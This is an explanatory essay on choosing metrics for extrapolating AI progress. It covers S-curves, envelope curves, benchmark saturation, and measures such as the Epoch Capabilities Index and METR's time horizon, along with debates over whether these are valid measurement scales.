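# Choosing Which Measure of AI Progress to Extrapolate When Technologies and Tests Saturate

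## S-curves, saturation and the metrics used for AI

Forecasters extrapolate a trend by fitting a line or curve to a quantity's past values and extending it beyond the last data point. They have used this method to predict the cost of renewable energy and computers' capacity to store and move data. They now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or write software.

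The method requires the forecaster to choose a quantity to plot, called the metric, and the shape of the curve to draw through it. For AI, forecasters usually plot the metric's frontier, the best value that any system had reached by each date. The frontier never gets worse, because a new model that doesn't beat the previous best leaves it unchanged.

Most metrics eventually saturate, ending trends that may have held for years. This happens when a technology reaches the limit of what it can do, or when every good system gets nearly full marks on a test. Much of the difficulty in extrapolating AI progress therefore lies in finding a metric that won't saturate before the forecast period ends.

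### Why a line through the steep part fails

An S-curve is the path of a technology that improves slowly at first, then fast, then levels off near a limit. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) calls these phases introduction, growth and maturity, and lists earlier work that fitted such curves to data including the population of Japan and the spread of electric generators.

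The dial-up modem, which connected home computers to the internet by telephone, is a familiar example of saturation. Early modems sent 300 bits per second, and successive standards raised this to 14,400 in 1991, 28,800 in 1994 and 56,000 in 1998. Speeds stopped rising there because the telephone network carried each call as a digital stream of 64,000 bits per second, which no modem could exceed. A straight line through the 1991 and 1998 figures rises by about 6,000 bits per second each year and would have predicted a modem of roughly 115,000 bits per second in 2008. That forecast would have been wrong because the earlier speeds, though accurate, gave no information about the limit.

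One might hope to do better by fitting the whole S-curve, ceiling included. The usual formula is the logistic function,

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where t is time, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and m is the date at which the curve is halfway up and at its steepest. Far below the ceiling this is almost the same as exponential growth, that is, growth by a constant percentage each year. Take two S-curves that start out identically, one heading for a ceiling of 100 and the other for 200. When the first has reached 4.8, the second stands at 4.9. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, and yet one curve ends up twice as high as the other. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own measurements: in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* it warns that small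 changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. Later data would fix the ceiling, but as Glavackij and colleagues point out, by then most of the development has already happened and the forecast is worth little.

Home internet connections kept getting faster after 1998 because cable and DSL replaced dial-up. A forecaster who plotted the fastest home connection of any kind, instead of the fastest modem, would have seen speeds keep rising. A curve that follows the best performance across successive technologies is called an envelope curve, and it is forecasters' main tool for projecting past the end of a single S-curve.

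### A technology at its limit, a test at its maximum

Writers on AI use "saturation" both for a technology that stops improving and for a test that can no longer measure improvement, and a forecaster who confuses the two will draw the wrong conclusion from a flat trend line.

A technology saturates when it nears the limit of what it can do, as the modem did. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, saturates when the best systems all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics that appeared in 2020. GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but scores rose by less than four points over the next two years,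 to 88.7% for GPT-4o and then 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Benchmark scores can level off in an S-curve even when the ability of AI models keeps growing steadily. The research group Epoch AI finds that scores on a benchmark follow a logistic curve as the general ability of models rises, so a wide range of abilities produces about the same score near 0% and near 100%. If ability grew by the same amount every year, the score might run 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. The yearly gain would shrink from 23 points to 3 while ability kept growing at the same rate.

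Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer an exact definition. A benchmark is saturated, on their account, when statistical noise hides any difference between the top models and those models also stand close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models bunch together for some other reason, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their index takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divides it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, with the best model at 92% and the fifth at 90%, the index comes to about 0.78, which they class as high. (They count the 10,000 questions as only 100, the square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the comparison.)

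But when the same two-point gap is between 40% and 38%, the index rises to about 0.92, although every model is failing most of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can reflect the limits of the current models, and that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. So the nearly half of 60 language benchmarks that they found saturated probably include both tests that can no longer measure progress and tests on which one generation of models had stalled. The classes are also sensitive to how questions are weighted, since counting every question at full weight moves more than four in five benchmarks into a different class, mostly a neighbouring one, though the ranking changes little.

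A saturated technology needs a successor, as the modem did, and a harder test will not improve it. A saturated test does need to be replaced by a harder one, because a better model would only add another score at the top.

AI forecasters have needed both remedies within a few years. For the tests, the lead author of MMLU co-wrote a much harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. By Lee's account, the best model scored 13.4% at its release, and a later one had reached 44.7% by April 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls such replacements "reset" benchmarks. They give scores room to rise again, but they also interrupt the trend. A drop from 90% on one exam to 13% on the next reflects a harder exam, but the two percentages alone don't show how much harder, so they aren't enough to continue a trend line from one exam to the next.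 Replacements also saturate, and Epoch AI puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years.

The clearest successor technology is the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. On a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The change was less clear-cut than the one from modems to cable, because models without reasoning were still improving when reasoning models passed them. They rose from about 126 points in March 2023 to about 138 in February 2025, with no visible limit. Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" is not a clean category, since over the same few months developers began to use more computing power when models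 answer, and heavier training by trial and reward.

Reasoning models also exposed a weakness in one method for getting more information from saturated tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that writing and checking new tasks takes too long to keep pace with the models, and tests whether the way a model solves easy problems can predict how it would do on hard ones. An AI judge saw only transcripts of correctly solved easy problems and compared the models in pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder, held-out problems, with about a fifth of the error they got from the saturated scores alone. However, judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method worked worst when the technology changed, which is also when a forecaster would most want it.

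### Five metrics for AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike a test score, it has no fixed maximum, though money and hardware limit it. It measures what goes into a model, so it misses improvements in how much ability developers get from each operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

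Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the sample. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training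 that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. It is easy to read and good for comparing models of similar strength, but its fixed maximum makes it a poor choice for tracking a trend over many years.

A stitched index is meant to measure progress using benchmarks without having a maximum score. It puts systems tested on different benchmarks on one scale by using the systems tested on both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) worked out the statistics in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies them to 41 benchmarks. The ECI has no upper limit and its units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are only 1.5 points apart on MMLU, but they score about 129 and 138 on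 the ECI, a gap nearly half as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the AI would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By Lee's account, it rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but measuring it requires tasks that are too long for the best model, and METR's older set became unreliable above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's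 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added far longer tasks.

### What the past can settle

If a single technology's S-curve is a bad guide, the obvious advice is to extrapolate a measure that successive technologies keep raising. Chained S-curves can be tested on AI's past progress by fitting them only to the data available at some past date and scoring their forecasts against later results. But the record is short, and reasoning models provide the only clear example of one technology succeeding another. The same test can show which of the five metrics have predicted later results well, and over what span of time.

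According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4, of March 2023, and GPT-5.2, of December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from about 126 to 153 on the ECI. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who looked only at the loss would have seen a technology near its limit, while one who looked only at the ECI would have seen rapid and fairly steady progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anyone choosing a metric today already knows which of these trends stayed steady, which makes it harder to judge how much of a metric's apparent reliability comes from hindsight.

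## How an envelope curve is built and what it assumes

Envelope curves grew out of military planning. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technological forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the US Army Air Forces on what wartime inventions implied for future research. Private companies adopted the practice during the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Ayres, a physicist, and Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer, helped turn it into a set of written methods. Ayres contributed a chapter on envelope curves to a 1968 handbook for industry and government, and Martino published a textbook, *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, in 1972. Their readers often had to plan 20 years ahead, and in that time a technology that nobody had yet built could replace the current one.

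### Drawing the curve

*Methods of Technological Forecasting* (Hetman, 1977), a survey written for NATO's aerospace advisory group, describes how to build an envelope curve. The forecaster picks a function, such as carrying people quickly, and a measure of performance that applies to every technology able to perform it. They then plot each technology's S-curve against time on the same graph, where the curves overlap, and draw a smooth curve that touches each one from above. Extending this curve gives the forecast. Hetman's example for speed starts with trains and cars, followed by piston-engine aircraft, gas-turbine aircraft, missiles and chemical rockets. It then continues to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000.

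Forecasters usually draw the graph on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies performance by the same factor. Growth by a constant percentage then appears as a straight line, and Hetman notes that many published envelopes look straight on this scale.

Finding the data is harder than drawing the curve. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) reported that reliable time-series data were often missing, even for stable or maturing technologies, and that forecasters had to collect them from widely scattered sources. An envelope needs such data for several successive technologies, including some no longer in use.

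### How fast the envelope rises

A little algebra shows what sets the slope. Number the technologies n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each a logistic curve like the one in the previous section:

fₙ(t) = Lₙ / (1 + e^(−k(t − mₙ))).

The envelope E(t) is the largest of these values at time t. Suppose that each technology's ceiling is r times the previous one, so Lₙ₊₁ = rLₙ, and that each arrives D years after the last, so mₙ₊₁ = mₙ + D. If we move D years forward and one technology along, the two extra D's cancel inside the exponent, which leaves

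fₙ₊₁(t + D) = r fₙ(t).

This holds for every technology in the series and therefore for the largest of them, so E(t + D) = rE(t). The envelope is multiplied by r every D years, so its average growth rate is ln(r)/D a year.

The formula works only if each technology grows faster in its early years than the envelope does, which means k must exceed ln(r)/D. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so with a smaller k the formula would give inventions from the far future a higher value today than anything in use.

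If r = 10 and D = 5, each technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before, and a new one arrives every five years. The average continuous growth rate is then ln(10)/5 = 0.46, which compounds to about 58% a year and doubles performance every 1.5 years. The steepness k doesn't affect this average, but it does affect how bumpy the envelope is. With k = 1, the continuous growth rate falls to about 6% a year just before one technology overtakes another and jumps to about 91% just after, compared with the average of 46%. A forecaster who looked only at the months before a takeover would see an apparent plateau.

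The table below uses the same ceilings (100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000) and midpoints (years 0, 5, 10 and 15). It compares the envelope when every technology arrives on time with two cases in which the third arrives three years late.

| Year | All on time | Only the third late | Third and all later ones late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,300 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 8,800 | 4,700 | 2,700 |
| 13 | 11,900 | 11,900 | 5,000 |
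| 14 | 26,900 | 26,900 | 7,300 |
| 15 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 8,800 |

If a three-year delay to the third technology also delays every later one, the envelope stays three years behind permanently. Three years of growth at this rate is a factor of 10^0.6, so performance ends up at about a quarter of the old trend. Because the envelope grows unevenly, the shortfall in a single year ranges from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 6.1. If only the third technology is late, the fourth overtakes it before it takes the lead, and the envelope is back on its old line by year 13.

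So a late arrival does lasting harm only if later technologies have to wait for it, which they often do. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes many inventions that depended on an earlier one. Large-scale aluminium production needed cheap electricity, and practical aircraft needed aluminium. Accurate clocks for navigation at sea needed good spring steel, which came only after a new steelmaking process in the 1740s.

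### The argument for extending the line

Nothing in the algebra shows that the past pattern will go on. A forecaster who extends an envelope beyond the current technology's ceiling relies on four premises:

1. The current technology will have successors.
2. They will arrive about as often as before.
3. Each will raise the ceiling by about as much as before.
4. The metric itself has no limit within the forecast period.

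Hetman justifies the envelope curve by arguing that technological development has a kind of inertia, in which the newest system takes over before the old one has reached its limits. Reasoning models fit this description because they overtook other language models while those were still improving. But calling this pattern "inertia" does not explain it, and each premise still has to be defended separately.

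**Successors will exist.** Ayres gives figures that test this assumption for petroleum refining, where "cracking" the heavier parts of crude oil into lighter ones yields more petrol per barrel. The first cracking process dates from 1913. New processes in 1922, 1936 and 1942 improved performance by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%, each over the one before. Growth averaged about 2.5% a year over those 29 years, and an envelope drawn in 1942 would have pointed to another doubling by about 1970. Writing 45 years after the last of these processes, Ayres reports no further improvement in performance.

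The usual reply is that forecasters see obstacles far more clearly than the ways around them, so a list of reasons why progress must stop will nearly always look stronger than it is. This is partly right. Someone who understood modems perfectly in 1998 would have had good reasons to expect no faster modem, but those reasons had no bearing on cable. The reply supports the premise that progress will continue only when the metric is broad enough to include a different kind of solution. A measure of petroleum cracking performance, for example, excludes electric cars, however good they become.

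Extrapolating an envelope curve assumes that new developments will arrive on time. Critics ask why each one should appear at exactly the right moment to keep the overall curve exponential. Modeling progress as a chain of S-curves does not determine how long the flat stretches between them will last.

Defenders answer that exact timing is unnecessary. If the gaps between technologies vary at random around a stable average, the slope of the envelope is the average of ln(r) divided by the average gap, and early arrivals offset late ones. Suppose the gap averages five years with a standard deviation of three. After four successors, the total time is uncertain by about six years, because independent errors grow with the square root of their number. In the worked example, a six-year error changes the performance level by a factor of about 16, but performance has risen 10,000-fold, so the growth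 rate is off by only about 30%. For the next successor alone, the uncertainty is three years on an average gap of five, or 60%. The averaging argument therefore supports forecasts that span many technologies much better than forecasts that depend on the next one, and AI has had only one clear succession so far.

The average gap may be stable because demand for better performance persists when a technology stalls, so money and researchers move to the alternatives. Ayres gives some support to this explanation by arguing that breakthroughs are not random events and that people who know a field foresee most of them. Alexander Graham Bell in Boston and Elisha Gray in Chicago filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, which suggests that several people were pursuing an opportunity they could all see. But Ayres also calls the exact timing of breakthroughs "very difficult to predict",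 and nuclear fusion is an example. Physicists had foreseen fusion power for decades and at first expected it to be little harder than fission. Then they found that the hot gas was unstable in every magnetic container they knew of, and the expected date of a working plant slipped year by year.

Sceptics can also point to AI's two "winters", periods when funding and confidence collapsed, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. But a graph of chess programs' playing strength over time shows no obvious sign of either. This was hard to see at the time. Ayres wrote in 1987 that progress in computer chess had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting how long machines would take to match the best players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

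The chess example supports the envelope by showing that AI progress can continue through a winter, even as confidence falls. But it is only one metric, and people who cite it today know that its curve kept rising, so it can't show that progress usually continues. Ayres mentions another case from the same period. IBM's researchers began work on a program to translate between English and Russian in the mid-1950s, and about three decades later no satisfactory one had reached the public. A graph of translation quality would probably have had a long flat stretch.

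**Each gain will be about as large as the last.** Ayres doubts this on general grounds. He compares a breakthrough to the opening of new land for settlement. Each unit of research yields a lot at first, because researchers share what they learn, and then less and less as they use up the best ideas. In refining, the gains stayed about the same size but became far more expensive to develop. The first cracking process cost $92,000 to develop and its successors cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, so the last cost about 160 times as much as the first.

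An envelope can level off even if successors keep arriving forever, because their gains can shrink. Suppose the first successor multiplies the ceiling by 10, the next by the square root of 10, the next by the fourth root, and so on. The total gain from infinitely many successors is 10^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 10², or 100. Each step would be half the size of the last on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster would need to see several steps to tell this pattern from ordinary variation.

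Faster arrivals can make up for smaller gains, because only the ratio of ln(r) to D matters. Budgets can also make up for smaller gains while they keep rising. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation works only while the forces behind a trend stay much the same, and research spending is often one of those forces. Hetman advises identifying the main causes of a trend before extending it, and including any sign that they are changing as a warning with the forecast.

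Extrapolating an envelope curve upward assumes that the metric has no limit of its own. Once the metric reaches a limit, the envelope stops rising, however many new technologies follow. Hetman expects the envelope itself to become a logistic curve in the long term. He reproduces a chart that extends the record of US combat aircraft speeds in two ways. An exponential trend continues past orbital velocity, 17,400 miles per hour, while an S-curve levels off towards it. Above that speed, an aircraft flying level would leave for a higher orbit, so the limit does not depend on the engine.

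Some limits show up when a forecaster compares one extrapolation with another. If sales of a product make up 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year while the economy grows by 3%, the product will be the whole economy in about 30 years. One of those two trends has to break before then, though we can't tell which one or when from the arithmetic alone. Any exponential trend must also break eventually. If the trend in the worked example continued for 400 years, the metric would rise by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

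Expecting an exponential to end soon has also been a poor guide, even though every exponential must end eventually. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend was about to level off, and the World Energy Outlook's repeated predictions for solar power are among the worst. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, finds biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels. A known limit, such as orbital velocity or a 100% score, is a good reason to stop the line at a definite height, but knowing only that some limit must exist helps very little in forecasting the next five years.

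### Whether single technologies follow S-curves

The method's inventors took it for granted that each technology follows an S-curve, an idea that came from biological growth. Hetman wrote that the biological comparison could remind analysts that development has stages, but that it wrongly implied that each technology has a life of its own, governed by some internal law.

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, checked the assumption against 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then stayed flat again, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed, whereas in the textbook account a new technology starts below the old one and crosses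 it once.

This finding weakens the envelope less than one might expect, because the derivation above did not assume a logistic shape. It assumed only that each technology's path is a copy of the last one, r times higher and D years later, and a staircase can meet that condition as well as an S-curve can. The finding does make it harder to judge from the shape of a technology's curve that the technology is finished, because a flat period is weak evidence of a ceiling if long flat periods often end in a jump.

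Glavackij and colleagues compared S-curve forecasts with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values. They forecast the number of research papers published in each technical field, so their test measures research activity, not performance. The two methods had similar errors in most fields, but in a small minority of emerging fields the S-curve's errors were about a hundred times larger. The researchers recommend ARIMA, the simpler method, and know of no quantitative study confirming that S-curves eventually appear in all areas of technology.

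Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of the disk-drive industry, had already found a different problem. Components improved along S-curves, but the curves levelled off at different points in different firms. Some companies got far more out of an old component than competitors who had given up on it. Christensen suggested that forecasting a technology's maturity may itself cause a slowdown, because a firm that believes the forecast moves its engineers elsewhere. An envelope is partly protected from this because it follows the best firm, but not if the whole industry believes the same forecast.

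He also looked at changes in the overall design of the drive, where the new design was often worse on the measure established customers cared about. Smaller drives held less data than the larger ones they eventually displaced, and they sold first to makers of smaller computers, who valued their size. A forecaster who plotted the highest capacity of any drive would have seen no sign of the new design for years. The envelope would have recorded capacity correctly but not shown the change that decided which firms survived.

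## What makes a quantity fit to extrapolate

As the disk-drive industry showed, accurate figures are little use to a forecaster who has chosen the wrong metric. A metric that is safe to extend has five properties:

- It measures a function that many different devices can perform.
- It has no ceiling that the trend could reach within the forecast period.
- Its units mean the same thing for early systems as for late ones.
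- Someone recorded it for every generation, or can still measure it.
- It bears on the outcome that the forecaster cares about.

### Functions and devices

For decades, computer makers advertised clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's 8080 ran at 2 megahertz in 1974 and the fastest Pentium 4 at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, a doubling about every 2.8 years. Extending that line to 2024 gives about 580 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 gigahertz, because higher speeds had made chips too hot to cool cheaply. Computations per dollar still kept rising, as manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processors on one chip and to build graphics chips that perform thousands of simple operations at once. Clock speed describes how one kind of circuit works, not how much computation buyers get for their money.

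In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee extend to energy a method they first used on information technology. They group technologies by whether they store, move or transform something, and track how well successive devices perform each operation. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) summarises the result as continuous progress in each operation, whichever device dominated at the time, with some differences between energy and information.

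Such metrics usually divide an output by a constraint. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) gives the examples of megabits per cubic centimetre for storage, millions of instructions per second per cubic centimetre for computation, and watt-hours per kilogram for energy storage. The right constraint depends on what users are short of, so a phone maker might divide by volume and a data centre by cost. These metrics work because a bit or a watt-hour is the same in every device. AI's function is something like doing intellectual work, and there is no agreed way to count that.

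### Ceilings, units and records

Percentage scores are the usual substitute, but they cannot exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises a set of charts that fit exponential curves to them. One chart covers GDPval, a test in which human judges compare AI work with that of human experts. Its curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The post is right that scores could not keep following this curve. It also concludes that AI progress is slowing, but scores so close to their maximum cannot show that.

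Switching to a metric with no maximum doesn't always remove the limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of the average time a system runs before making a mistake. This can rise to infinity, but an infinite value only means that the system gets 100% of a certain kind of task right. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

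Units can change their meaning too. Computations per dollar need a correction for inflation, which published price indexes supply, but benchmark scores have no equivalent correction. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point gain means that a new model solved 60 more problems, but it could reflect either a large improvement in mathematical ability or a single new skill that all 60 problems required. Vaintrob trusts such scores to rank models loosely but would not extend a trend line through them.

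One response is to define the unit in terms of human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a difficulty level of −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated for each kind of ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred a level 2 question. The unit would keep its meaning when a harder test replaced an easier one. But nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to adjust the results of known samples, such as the schoolchildren who sit the international PISA tests. The base-10 scale also ends just below level 10, where only one person alive can answer, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that nobody had solved.

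Missing records are a smaller problem for AI than they were for the materials forecasters of 1971, since researchers can often run an old model on a new test, but they seldom do so for every benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, found no benchmark with a score for every model in its data. To keep a single scale across generations of tests, it looks for benchmarks that have at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and on which the later models' scores still differ.

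### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether a unit keeps its meaning depends partly on the metric's type of scale. Romero and colleagues use a classification that S. S. Stevens published in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be an inch or a mile. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale has both equal steps and a true zero, as length and the Kelvin temperature scale do.

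Different claims about progress require different kinds of scale. Saying that one model is better than another requires only a ranking. Saying that progress is speeding up means comparing the size of two gains, which requires an interval scale. "Twice as good" and "growing by 40% a year" also require a true zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but it is a rise of 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in Kelvin. Likewise, scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because Epoch AI chose both numbers.

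### One set of scores, three shapes

In four years of the earlier example of a benchmark that levels off, the best model scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The odds are the share of questions the model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Year | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
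| 3 | 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 19.0 | 2.9 |

Measured in percentage points, progress is slowing, with gains of 23, 15 and 7. The log-odds rise almost linearly, by about 1 a year, so the odds grow exponentially, multiplying by roughly 2.7 each year. All three columns contain the same information, and each matters to somebody. A firm that earns a fee for every correct answer would earn 90% more in year 4 than in year 1. A firm that must send out an engineer after every failure would see its successes per failure rise 19-fold.

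The scale also affects the forecast, because forecasters tend to draw straight lines. A straight line fitted to the percentages predicts 114% in year 5. If each gain continues to be 8 points smaller than the last, the prediction is 94%, a decline. A straight line through the log-odds predicts about 98%, and so does an exponential curve through the odds, since it is the same line on another scale. "Linear" and "exponential" can therefore describe the same forecast, and an argument over which word fits AI may not be about what will happen next.

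The Elo rating scale used in chess is logarithmic, with each 400 points of lead multiplying a player's expected odds by ten. A chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord points out that papers describe chess AI's progress as only linear when they could equally well have called it exponential.

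### Lewis's argument that AI capability has no good axis

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this ambiguity affects every existing measure of AI. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves upward ever more steeply. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither measures capability itself.

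The first premise is that claims about the speed or size of progress, such as "AI is hitting a wall", need at least an interval scale. This follows from the definition of an interval scale, and the replies to Lewis mostly do not dispute it.

The second premise concerns the two links between a measurement and what people care about, one from the test result to the ability tested and the other from that ability to the one of interest. Loose links are enough to rank abilities, since someone who beats a classmate on a maths test is probably better at maths. Measuring how far apart abilities are requires both links to be almost as regular as a physical law. Scoring six out of ten when someone else scores four does not mean being 50% better at maths. Sprinting is an exception, because a runner who covers 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast. Running speed also helps a footballer,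 but nobody could work out footballing ability from a sprint time.

Third, Lewis argues that no AI metric has two such tight links:

- **Elo ratings** measure the chance of winning, which is nearly all there is to being good at chess. Most work has no opponent, however, and a model that outscores another on coding tests 999 times in 1,000 is not a thousand times better at coding.
- **The ECI** gets its distances from an assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped relation to ability, so that a rise from 27% to 50% counts for about as much as one from 88% to 95%. Without a shared shape, the data fix only the order of the models.
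- **Pretraining loss** is a precise measure of something else, like reaction time in people. Reacting twice as fast doesn't make a person twice as clever.
- **The time horizon** has a true zero and an intuitive unit, but leads to strange conclusions when read as capability. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. On that reading, a single upgrade added more capability than the whole previous history of AI.

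Lewis concedes that the last comparison may be unfair, since the uncertainty is large at that end of the scale. Any quantity that doubles also gains as much in its latest doubling as it had accumulated before. This doesn't seem absurd in a savings account, because money is the thing being counted. The comparison is a good reason not to equate the horizon with capability, but it doesn't show that the horizon's exponential growth is unreal.

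Lewis suggests an explanation for that growth, which is that if the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in ability will make the horizon grow exponentially. Each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had timed on the same tasks. Lewis thinks this matters less for the trend, because a faster group would shorten all the tasks by a similar factor.

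The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, but changes in the tests could have produced both accelerations, so their agreement may not be independent evidence of faster progress. Benchmark developers were turning to multi-step reasoning at about the time that reasoning models arrived, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's set also combines a group of short tasks with a group of longer ones, and the horizon starts to rise faster near the point where the two groups meet. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the statistical model could have measured a real acceleration correctly even if newer benchmarks are sharper.

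### Replies to Lewis

One reader of Lewis's post on the EA Forum replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another objected that temperature, Lewis's model of a good scale, is not simple either. Different kinds of thermometer give the same reading only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match, and even Kelvin is a convention adopted after many years. This weakens the contrast between temperature and AI, but Lewis had already cited thermometers as a case where theory and measurement gradually improved each other. AI capability has few fixed points, comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water, for checking a scale.

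Others argued that the time horizon becomes a straight line once you take its logarithm, which removes the conflict with the ECI. Lewis replied in the discussion of the post's LessWrong copy that a logarithm makes the graph easier to read but doesn't settle whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. A commenter there noted that the ECI and the time horizon have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that they reflect a common ability. Lewis accepted this as partial support for the view that some models are more capable across the board. A high correlation supports the ranking of the models, but it can't establish how large the capability gaps between them are.

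The choice of S-shaped curve matters little for the ECI's overall shape. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, which fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data cannot show which curve is right. The ECI also has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. However, neither test allows the curve's shape to vary from one benchmark to another, a possibility that worries Lewis.

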